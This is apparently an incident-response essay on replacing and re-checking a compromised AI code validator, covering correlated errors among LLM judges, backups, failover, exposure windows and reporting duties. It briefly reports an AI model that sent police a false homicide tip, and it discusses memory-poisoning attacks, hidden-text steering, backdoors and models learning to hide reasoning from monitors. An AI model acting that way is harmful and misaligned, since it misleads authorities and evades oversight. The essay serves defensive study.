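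P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two results is P(both miss) − *p*₁*p*₂, and their standard deviations are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Substituting these and rearranging gives the formula.

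If each validator misses 10% of bad changes and the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of bad changes, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The backup therefore misses 55% of the bad changes that the first validator missed.

Some correlation arises because some bad changes are hard for every validator to catch. Suppose half of the bad changes are easy, so that each validator misses 2% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 18%. Each validator still misses 10% overall. Two validators with nothing else in common would both miss (0.02² + 0.18²) ÷ 2 = 1.64% of bad changes, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.07.

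Engineers learned this before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same "Launch Interceptor Program" without communicating. Each version then faced a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

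They limited that conclusion to the one problem they had set. Later work on the same versions found that a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the coinciding failures. Ghanem reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of programmers and also found substantial common failures.

A backup can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can be more reliable than one even if they aren't independent. Littlewood and Miller, whom Ghanem cites, showed that deliberately different methods can in principle do better than they would if their failures were independent. In the formula, *r* would then be negative, because each checker would be strongest where the other is weak.

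### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

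This percentage measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula. Validators that can only approve or block have just one way to be wrong about a bad change, so two that both miss it always agree. The study's test of models as judges is closer to the company's problem. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider. A backup from the same family as the company's coding agents may be lenient for the same reason.

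Two papers measured the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The last column below gives the formula's results for their correlations, assuming each validator misses 10%.

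| Models compared | Average correlation of errors | Share of the first validator's misses that the backup repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validators, for comparison | 0 | 10% |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 16% |
| Small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 28% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60% |

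The three frontier models come from three companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models in the study, those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. The shared difficulty of the questions explains only part of the correlation. In Kohli's main dataset, the amount of human disagreement on each question accounted for 7 to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

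The low correlation in the table is a weak reason to pair a frontier validator with a small open-weight backup, because the open-weight judges were often wrong. They erred on about 34% of the pairs, compared with about 8% for the three frontier judges. With those rates in the formula, a second frontier judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors and an open-weight judge about 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The open-weight judge would also disagree with the frontier judge on roughly 35% of all cases. At 10,000 changes a day, that would produce about 3,500 disputes for reviewers who can read 300. These error rates come from contested choices between two answers, and clear-cut code faults may be easier to judge.

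Adding more models doesn't help much either. Kohli calculates that the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, using

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. Human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same measure, so people share mistakes too, though apparently fewer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, still found only about two effective votes among 32 models.

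In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the models got different questions right, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. Choosing panel members that make different errors seems more promising. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate models, whose votes were largely redundant, with much lower-ranked ones. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the measured diversity of the panel's errors rose by at least a quarter.

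One line of work on attacks, rather than ordinary mistakes, is more hopeful. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a second model check the first one's reading of a computer screen, reasoning that an attack built for one model rarely works on another, but their own attacks got past the check.

### Choosing a backup that fails differently

A backup validator from another vendor can still share flaws with the one it replaces. Ghanem lists six things that two checkers can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and prompts, checking method, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps some of the lineage, but it leaves the company's own prompt in place. If that prompt wrongly describes a dangerous function as safe, two unrelated models will both approve changes that call that function.

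The company can measure some of this before an incident. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If the backup misses 15% of the dangerous changes written by the company's coding agents but only 5% of those planted by outside testers, the ratio is three, and testing it only on the planted changes would greatly overstate how well it checks the agents' work.

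An average correlation can also hide the most important fault. If the suspect now approves every change in one class, *p*₁ is 1 within that class, so the square root in the formula is zero and both validators miss with probability *p*₂. The company then needs only the backup's miss rate on that class, which it can estimate directly by testing the backup on fresh examples.

Running the backup on a different model does not protect it from an intruder whose stolen password opens both validators. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested a related problem, in which an AI agent acts on doubtful information only if two trusted sources confirm it. Louck compromised two sources in the same administrative domain, that is, with the same operator or upstream supplier. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that counted sources, but never against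 one that counted each domain only once. When the two compromised sources belonged to separate domains, both monitors failed 67% of the time, and requiring a third source restored protection.

The experiment concerned an agent's memory and used only three models, but its counting rule also applies here. If one administrator account can change both the validator and its backup, the two should count as one validator when the company assesses its protection against tampering. The company should give the backup a separate cloud account and signing key, and the people who can change it should be different from those who can change the validator. Differences in how the two models read text matter more for resisting steering, while protection against a training defect requires that developers made the models differently.

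### The acceptance test

A company that switches to an untested backup may replace a suspect validator with a worse one. The backup should pass five checks before it gets any authority.

1. Origin. Engineers compare the hashes and signatures of the weights, adapters, prompt, thresholds and serving software with a record made before the exposure window. A signature shows who released a file, not that the file is sound.
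2. Credentials. The backup uses new ones that the suspect could never have read.
3. Known answers. The backup judges fresh cases from every important class, with extra cases from the class that raised the alarm. The set needs sound changes as well, because a backup that blocks everything would get a perfect score on bad ones.
4. Deliberate breakage. Engineers disable part of the backup and confirm that its test results get worse.
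5. A trial without authority. The backup judges real work while the gates ignore its verdicts.

In the fourth check, Wu took each of the six known bad reports, switched off the one rule that should have caught it, and confirmed that the report then got through. Wu had reason to be suspicious, having once found 67 checks in the same system that had been running empty commands for months. Engineers can't switch off a single rule inside a language model, but they can delete the passage on permissions from its prompt and see whether it starts to approve bad permission changes. If the results don't change, either the passage had no effect or the test can't detect the difference. They can also replace the backup with a program that approves everything and confirm that the alarm sounds.

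Wu's observer also went through a long trial without authority. On its first production run it misclassified a repeated star-rating field as filler text, an error that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule, and the observer then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. Wu had set the criteria for promotion before looking at the trial data: no unfixed pattern of false alarms, almost no overhead on quiet days, and either a confirmed catch or a clean run.

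Allowing a clean run to count is reasonable for an observer that only sends alerts, but too lenient for a validator, since a broken validator would also flag nothing. The company should plant known-bad changes in the trial and require the backup to catch them.

Just before giving the observer authority, Wu discovered that the switch wouldn't have worked, because the program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing the setting. Even after that repair, the observer's findings on the first day reached the scoring step too late to affect any score, though its report incorrectly showed that they had. Over 12 days with authority, the observer raised no alarms, and Wu reports its precision as undefined instead of claiming a success. This is one operator's account of a system built with Claude, which also drafted the paper, but the failures it lists make it more believable. It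 gives the company a strong reason to send a harmless bad change through the whole path and check that the gate blocks it.

A 26-day trial takes too long to run during an incident, so the company has to do the full test beforehand and repeat it whenever it changes the backup. During the incident, it can check the signatures and credentials, run a few hundred known-answer cases and test the gates, perhaps within the hour that the gates can comfortably hold all changes.

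### The switch

A badly timed failover can leave either no validator or two validators in charge. The numbered terms of authority used in quarantine prevent an old verdict from counting, but the order of the failover steps still matters.

At 10:00 the company tells every gate to hold. At 10:02 it raises the term from 7 to 8, and by 10:04 it has confirmed that every gate refuses a test approval marked 7. The backup receives the signing key for term 8 only after this check, and at 10:07 the gates begin to accept its verdicts. About 195 changes arrive during those seven minutes. The backup judges them all, along with any the suspect had approved that had not yet gone live. For a moment no validator is in charge, but this does no harm because the gates are holding.

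A gate that the company can't reach is harder to deal with, because it may still accept term 7. A lease solves this by limiting how long each gate accepts a validator's authority, say to five minutes at a time. If nobody renews the lease, the gate holds all work. The company then only has to wait for the lease to run out, plus a margin for slow clocks, before it starts the backup. However, a fault in the renewal service stops all the gates.

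Having two active validators is dangerous if either one alone can approve a change for release. If both must approve, the overlap only makes the gate stricter, so a company that distrusts both validators could use that rule for its most sensitive code.

Engineers of proof-of-stake blockchains have taken this problem seriously. In these systems, a "validator" is a participant who deposits money as a guarantee and runs software that signs votes on which blocks of transactions to accept. On Ethereum, an operator whose validator goes offline loses a little money. If the validator signs two conflicting votes, the operator forfeits part of the deposit and the network expels the validator. Operators have incurred this penalty by starting a backup with the same key while the original was still running. Some validator software now checks for another copy's votes for several minutes before it signs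 anything. The penalty is larger when many validators commit the offence at around the same time, as can happen when their operators share a fault.

Ethereum penalizes a short gap much less than an overlap, and a short gap is also much less harmful in the company's code pipeline. But a monitor watching agents that are already at work can't leave a gap unless the operator also pauses the agents.

Replacing a validator quickly creates a different danger, because the replacement may itself be faulty. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand. A program that checked such updates should have rejected the file, but a bug let it pass. CrowdStrike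 then sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. The update was routine, but CrowdStrike had designed that kind of update to go out quickly in response to new threats. A company replacing its validator is under the same pressure to act quickly.

The invented company can switch to its backup in stages while the gates hold all other changes. The backup starts with 100 high-consequence changes, and people read each one before it goes live. The original validator normally blocked about 2% of such changes, so 40 blocks would suggest a bad threshold. Zero blocks would prove little, because a sound backup would block none about 13% of the time by chance. After 1,000 changes, which take the backup about two and a half hours, a sound backup should have blocked about 20, and zero blocks would clearly indicate failure.

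### Spending the backup's 10,000 checks

Under the mixed rule for the queue, the backup and reviewers use all 10,300 of their daily readings on new changes, leaving none for testing the backup or checking whether someone is disguising dangerous changes as harmless ones to get them released unread. A better plan would accept slightly lower throughput to make room for both checks.

| Use of the backup | Checks per day | Changes the original would have blocked |
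|---|---|---|
| All high-consequence changes | 6,000 | 120 |
| Medium-consequence changes | 3,500 | 15 |
| Random sample of released low-consequence changes | 300 | Fewer than 1 |
| Known-answer tests | 200 | Not applicable |

The high-consequence changes come first because checking them finds about twenty times as many blockable changes per check as checking the low-consequence ones, and each blockable change could do more harm. Checking the sample of low-consequence changes will usually find nothing. But if an attacker pushed 200 disguised changes through the low-consequence route in a day, the sample would include at least one about 95% of the time, giving the backup a chance to recognise it.

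The drawback is a longer queue. The gates now hold 10,500 medium-consequence changes a day instead of 9,700, so the backlog after three days is 31,500 instead of 29,100.

The company can then assign the 300 human readings to the changes where a new validator is most likely to be wrong. About half cover the changes the backup blocks, which should number around 135 a day, because a model new to the company's code may block sound work. The other 150 cover the type of change that raised the alarm, if investigators can describe it well enough for a fixed rule to find examples.

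Two dangerous changes of that class arrive each day. If the backup misses 10% of them, it lets one through about every five days. If the rule finds them all and reviewers independently miss 20%, the backup and the reviewers both miss 2%, or one change every 25 days. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 5.6%, or about one every nine days. Showing reviewers the backup's verdict before they decide would probably raise the correlation.

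## Re-checking past approvals and returning a validator to service

The backup now reviews new changes, but the changes that the suspect validator approved are still running. The invented company has to decide which of them to recheck, and later whether to restore the validator's authority.

A useful precedent for the re-check is a software bug at Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website. A domain's owner can publish a "CAA record" naming the authorities that may issue certificates for it, and Let's Encrypt sometimes has to check that record again just before issuing. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), when a request covered several domains that needed a second check, the software checked one of them several times and skipped the others. Although the bug involved no attacker or AI, the check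 did a validator's job, and Let's Encrypt had to work out which past approvals to undo.

### Dating the exposure window

Suppose the company quarantines its validator at noon on day 9. The earliest dangerous change that investigators know the validator approved was at noon on day 6. The validator last passed a full test, with cases from every important class, at noon on day 0.

The exposure window lasts three days and contains 119,400 approvals if it starts at the first proven-bad verdict, or nine days and 358,200 approvals if it starts at the last proven-good state. The company should use the longer window until evidence narrows it, because the change from day 6 is only the earliest found so far. The window ends when the last gate stops acting on the validator's verdicts, which may be hours after the announced containment, as happened with one of Trivy's add-ons.

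A validator counts as "proven good" only if it passed a test that this fault would have made it fail. A clean result on ordinary cases proves little about a backdoor. The start of the re-check window also depends on the cause. For tampering, the window can start at the last time every fingerprint matched, including those of the prompt and the gate. For steering, it may go back to the first submission that could have carried hidden text, and for a defect in the model, it goes back to the model's first day in service. The company doesn't know the cause yet, so it should keep all its older records in case it has to extend the window.

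Saved copies can shorten the search. If the company has one for each day, it can run the cases that the validator got wrong on the copy from the middle of the window, then repeat this with whichever half contains the change. Four rounds are enough for nine days. This works if the fault is in the saved files and stayed there once it appeared, but it can't date steering, because steering doesn't change those files.

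Let's Encrypt first dated the start of its fault to 25 July 2019 and later moved it to 23 August, according to *CAA Rechecking bug* (jsha, 2020), the incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Programmers had added the faulty code in April, but it had no effect until someone switched on a feature in August. The first estimate was the safer error because it would have led staff to check too many certificates rather than too few.

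### What a random sample can show

The company can't quickly read 358,200 approvals, so it might draw 3,000 at random. If a fraction *q* of the approvals is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

If a sample of 3,000 approvals contains no bad ones, the upper bound on the rate of bad approvals is about 0.1%, so the window could still contain about 358 of them. This assumes that the reader makes no mistakes. If the reader misses 10% of bad changes, the bound rises to about 397 bad approvals.

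A sample of 3,000 changes would probably reveal a widespread failure but could easily miss a few targeted approvals. If the validator had wrongly approved even 1% of all changes, the sample would contain about 30 bad ones. In the running example, the validator approves two dangerous changes of one class each day, or 18 in nine days, and the sample would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading about 55,000 changes, which is half a year's work for the human reviewers. If an attacker needed only one approval, the company would have to read 95% of the changes in the window to have the same chance of finding it.

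A bad approval in the sample doesn't prove a compromise either. If all 200 of its daily blocks were correct, a sound validator with the usual 5% miss rate would still approve about ten bad changes a day, or roughly 95 in nine days. The company should compare its findings with a sample from before the window.

### Ranking the approvals

Ranking works better than sampling against a targeted attack, provided the company can guess what an attacker would want.

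| | Read first | Read later |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Login, payments, permissions, the release pipeline | Documentation, internal displays |
| Reversibility | Harm that will soon become permanent, such as a payment run due tonight | Changes that an engineer can undo at any time |
| Submitter | New accounts, submitters whose approval rate jumped during the window, changes resubmitted after a block | Submitters with nothing unusual in their record |

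Reviewers should rank approved changes by consequence first, then use the other two factors to order the changes within each level. An attacker may be using a trusted colleague's account, so a submitter's record can move a change up the list but should never remove it.

The backup has no spare capacity, so suppose the company rents machines to run a second copy of it, which can re-read 10,000 approvals a day. The window contains 52,920 high-consequence approvals, which the copy can re-read in just over five days. If all 18 dangerous changes are among them and the backup misses 10%, it finds about 16. Re-reading the same number of approvals chosen at random from the whole window would find two or three. The company can then sample the other 305,280 approvals, in case the attacker wanted something that looked unimportant.

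Let's Encrypt had an unusually clear way to decide which certificates to revoke first. The fault affected 3,048,289 certificates that were still valid, but only 445 of them covered domains whose current records prohibited Let's Encrypt from issuing. Staff gave those 445 the highest priority.

### Wrongful blocks

A compromised validator may also have blocked sound work. Someone who tampered with it might want it to reject the fix for a vulnerability they were exploiting. The validator blocked only 1,800 changes in the nine days, and the second copy of the backup can review them all in under five hours. People should then check the changes that the backup would have approved, starting with security fixes.

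Changing the verdict is not enough to undo a wrongful block. After nine days, the blocked change may no longer fit the code, and the coding agent may have submitted something else to get past the block. The validator probably approved that replacement, which may be worse than the original. A wrongful block by a content classifier, or by a validator that helps decide who gets credit, has harmed a person, who may need a new decision as well as a notice.

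### Following the verdicts onward

By the time the company finds a bad approval, the change may have given someone access or helped to train another model.

| What the approval led to | Reverse | Re-check | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed work | It matches the known bad class and little depends on it | It is high-consequence, or many later changes depend on it | It is low-consequence and will soon be replaced |
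| Permissions | Immediately, if they give access to anything sensitive | What the holder did with the access | They cover only material that is already public |
| Models trained on the verdicts | The model is unreleased and a copy from before the window exists | The model is in use, or no earlier copy exists | Tests find no difference from a model trained without those verdicts |

Permissions need the quickest action because their holders can keep using them, perhaps to create more. Suspending one also does little harm, since the company can restore it after a fresh approval. But taking away access doesn't undo what somebody did with it, so investigators need to look for new accounts, copied keys and altered contact details.

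Reversing deployed work can do more damage than leaving it alone. Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke every certificate affected by its CAA rechecking bug by 5 March 2020. By that deadline it had revoked 1,711,396 of them, or 56%. These were certificates that had been replaced, were not in use, or were prohibited by current records. Most of the others were still in use. According to jaas in *Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug*, revoking those would have led many people to look up how to turn off their browser's revocation checks, and they would probably never have turned them back on.

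Let's Encrypt had an obvious interest in avoiding the disruption, but the argument is convincing for a fault that had probably caused few wrongful certificates. Twice a week, staff looked for remaining certificates that owners had since replaced, and revoked them. By 4 May, 124,940 remained, while staff had projected 532,821 if they only waited for certificates to expire. None were left by 29 May. The 90-day lifetime of each certificate limited how long a wrongful one could stay valid, but an approved software change doesn't expire unless the company sets an expiry date.

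jaas concedes that the same reasoning would apply whenever an authority has to revoke millions of certificates at once. An operator that can't reverse approvals in bulk will therefore tend to accept them, however dangerous they are. Let's Encrypt's answer was to plan a system for replacing certificates automatically before the deadline. For the invented company, the equivalent is to record which validator approved each change and to practise undoing a day's worth.

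### Models trained on bad verdicts

Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a scorer rewards the better ones. If the company uses its validator as the scorer, every approval of a dangerous change rewards the coding agent for writing it. Eighteen bad approvals are only 0.005% of the window, but their effect can be larger than that share suggests, because an agent rewarded for dangerous changes may write more of them.

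OpenAI had a mostly harmless case of this when a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the pattern to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training when staff found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, and mentions of creatures rose again.

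Training on a compromised validator's verdicts could give a model a slight preference for weak permission checks, which would be hard to notice. The company should list every training run that used those verdicts, including runs still under way. If it goes back to an earlier copy of a model, it should also remove the suspect verdicts before training resumes. Any tests of the model have to use a different validator, since the model may have learned exactly what the suspect one fails to detect.

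Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI re-checked finished training runs for a related fault. In some runs for recent OpenAI models, AI graders could see the written reasoning of the models they were scoring. A model rewarded on its reasoning might learn to leave out thoughts that a monitor would object to. OpenAI built a tool to detect the fault, scanned earlier runs and concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and the reviewer mostly agrees.

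Anthropic made a similar error, which exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. Both companies' graders may have given correct verdicts, but a wrong verdict could spread through several models in the same way.

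### The Triton attack

The Saudi plant Petro Rabigh put its safety system back into service too early after its safety controller malfunctioned in 2017. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) dates the first shutdown to 2 June. Engineers treated it as a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after seven days without a thorough security investigation.

The attackers had another two months in the network. Investigators found the malware, later named Triton, only after six controllers shut the plant down again on 4 August. The plant lost ten days and about $938,000 in revenue. It could have been far worse, because the controllers were meant to prevent accidents such as toxic gas releases.

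The laboratory compiled its study from public reports, so the accounts of people involved matter more, and they conflict. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, said the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, had blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical failure. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) includes Schneider's reply that the plant removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory, and that the processors lost their memory once they had no power. Schneider's engineers could test only whether the processors performed their safety function. The engineers found no fault and sent the processors back.

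Schneider also says it was not on site in June, which contradicts E&E News. The sources also disagree on dates. The laboratory dates the June shutdown to the 2nd, a Friday, but Gutmanis and E&E News describe a Saturday, and Dark Reading puts the second shutdown on 7 August. In both Schneider's account and that of E&E News, nobody recognised an attack in June and the plant restarted. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, American prosecutors allege that the malware caused both shutdowns.

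If Schneider is right, the plant restarted without any explanation for the shutdown, and "no fault found" should have worried people. In an invented example, 10% of such shutdowns come from tampering and the rest from ordinary faults, and the laboratory's tests detect 80% of ordinary faults but only 30% of tampering. Out of 1,000 shutdowns, the tests would find nothing in 70 cases of tampering and 180 ordinary faults. A clean result would therefore raise the chance of tampering from 10% to 28%.

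The returned processors may well have been clean, since they had lost their memory, but the attackers could still get in. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, they later installed an improved version of the malware on another controller. Somebody had left that controller, like the one in June, in "program" mode, in which it accepts new code. Idaho National Laboratory reports that operators had seen alarms about that mode but dismissed them because procedures only required them to acknowledge the alarms once a day.

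Even the second restart, on 14 August, may have come too early. When the plant changed its passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the attackers changed the phone numbers on some accounts and captured the codes, according to E&E News. Prosecutors allege that one of the attackers was back in the network several weeks after the August shutdown, looking for records of how the refinery had responded. The invented company should keep its own incident records in a system that its validator's credentials never gave access to.

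### Conditions for return

These conditions apply once the company has established a compromise, not after a single alarm followed by clean retests.

1. Investigators have established the cause and removed it, including any access an intruder still has. Their explanation should account for every known bad verdict.
2. Engineers have rebuilt the validator from a verified source that predates the window, on new machines and with new credentials. Repairing the suspect copy could leave something behind.
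3. The rebuilt validator passes tests on the cases it got wrong and on fresh variants of them. The preserved faulty copy must fail the same tests.
4. It has completed a trial without authority, like the one for a backup.
5. Someone other than its builders has signed off, with the power to refuse.

Let's Encrypt met the third condition well. Its old test requested a certificate for only one domain, so it could not have revealed a fault that appeared only when a request covered several. Staff wrote a new test and confirmed that it caught the fault in earlier versions of the software.

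For its own test, the invented company can reuse the threshold of twenty misses in 200 cases, with fresh cases that all come from the class that raised the alarm. The trial on real work reveals wrongful blocks and faults in the connection to the gates. A two-week trial would include about 28 real changes of the dangerous class. For the first month after the validator gets its authority back, the company can require the backup's approval as well as the validator's for high-consequence changes.

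Let's Encrypt resumed issuing certificates just over two hours after it had stopped, without a long trial. That was reasonable because engineers had found the exact lines of code at fault and could reproduce the problem at will. Engineers usually can't trace a language model's bad verdict to specific lines of code, so an AI validator needs a longer trial.

Even so, Let's Encrypt had missed the fault eleven days earlier, when a member of its user community suggested that some records were going unchecked. Staff saw in the logs that checks were taking place and concluded that only an error message was wrong. At both Let's Encrypt and Petro Rabigh, technically skilled people accepted the more comfortable explanation. The person who signs off should ask what traces an attack would have left and whether anybody looked for them.

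Extra safeguards can cause new problems. Let's Encrypt planned to have an automatic review of its logs running within eight weeks, but the work took months longer. Once, while a data centre was down for maintenance, the new log connection filled a queue and stopped all certificate issuance. The company should test any new check on its validator as carefully as it tests the validator itself.

### Retirement, and causes nobody finds

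The company should retire the validator if the defect is in the base model and retraining hasn't removed it, if nobody has a copy they can trust, or if the vendor won't reveal enough to meet the first condition. Retirement also makes sense when a different model can do the work and the investigation would cost more than the switch. The company still has to keep an archived copy as evidence and find every other gate that uses the same model.

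Sometimes investigators confirm that a validator gave bad verdicts but never learn why. The company then can't narrow its nine-day estimate of the exposure window, and it should record the cause as unknown instead of naming the most likely fault. The replacement should share as little as possible with the old validator, and this applies to the prompt too. The old one can still read submissions to provide extra warnings if it runs in isolation, but its approval should never again be enough to let a change through.

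## Deciding whom to notify and when

The invented company can reverse a bad approval in its own code, but it can't replace a customer's stolen password or search a vendor's logs, so it has to tell the people who can about the compromise. The law entitles some of them to notice within a day or so, while others would waste effort if the company called them after one failed test.

### Who can use the news

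| Audience | What they can do | Cost of telling them early | Cost of telling them late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision-makers | Hold the queue, pay for the re-check, pause dependent work | A few interrupted evenings | Nobody with authority acts, and legal deadlines pass unnoticed |
| The validator's vendor | Preserve the model version and logs, test other customers' copies | The vendor may fix the fault and erase the evidence | Logs expire |
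| Customers relying on the verdicts | Delay updates, replace passwords, search their own systems | Needless work, and less attention to the next warning | Harm continues where the company can't see it |
| Regulators | Link related cases, warn others, order corrections | Staff time, and a report that may need correcting | Penalties, and a wider incident |
| Police | Obtain records from third parties, trace an intruder | They may investigate an accident | Those records disappear |
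| Other operators of the same validator | Run the tests that it failed | Attackers may hear of the weakness first | The same fault continues at other gates |

The quarantine threshold formula, *p** = *Q* ÷ (*Q* + *L*), also gives a rough order for these calls if *Q* is the cost of a needless warning and *L* is the extra loss from a late one. Suppose a call to the vendor costs $1,000 in staff time, while waiting a week during a real compromise would cost $500,000 because the vendor's logs would expire. The threshold is then about 0.2%, so the company should call after its first alarm, when the probability of a compromise is just under 2.5%.

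If 500 business customers each spend $400 checking their systems after a warning, the warning costs $200,000. If a week's delay in a real compromise would cost them $1 million, the company should warn them once the probability of compromise exceeds about 17%. It should therefore wait for the second alarm, which raises the probability to 39%. A company that counts only its own losses will set this threshold too high, because most of the damage falls on its customers.

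These figures apply while the compromise is only suspected. If investigators find a dangerous change running in a customer's system, the company should tell that customer immediately, whatever the state of the validator.

The call to the vendor should begin with a request to preserve the model and its logs. It should use a channel the validator can't read, since a validator that reviews code may have access to the tickets in which engineers discuss it. A person should approve every outside notice, because an AI agent that contacts the authorities by itself can do harm. For example, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

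Other operators mostly need the test cases that the validator failed. Publishing those cases would show attackers what the validator misses, so the company should pass them on privately, through the vendor or a national cybersecurity agency. The vendor may have commercial reasons to withhold them, which is an argument for using both channels.

The company also has to settle who decides. The Coalition for Secure AI's table of roles makes the legal team accountable for external communications, which the communications staff carry out. But under the same table, the lawyers are informed rather than consulted when someone declares an incident. That is too little, because the facts behind the declaration may already have started a legal deadline.

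### Duties that follow from the harm

None of the main reporting rules lists a compromised validator as a reportable event, so the duty to report usually depends on what the validator let through. For example, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents in which the system directly or indirectly led to serious harm. A validator that failed for a week without harming anyone would not qualify, but one that wrongly refused loans might if the refusals broke discrimination law.

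The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Rule | Applies to | Trigger | First deadlines | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
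| EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving the model, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Voluntary code; the legal duty behind it dates from August 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | May 2018 |
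| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 for a fuller notification | October 2024, through national laws |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 for a fuller notification | September 2026 for reporting |
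| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes injury | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, on similar lines to California's | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US CIRCIA rule | Companies in 16 critical sectors, except most small businesses | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | Not yet in force |

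For the invented company, the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act matter most, because a dangerous code change can expose personal data, interrupt a service or leave a hole in a product. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lengthening the GDPR's limit to 96 hours and confining the duty to high-risk breaches, so the company should check the current text when it writes its plan.)

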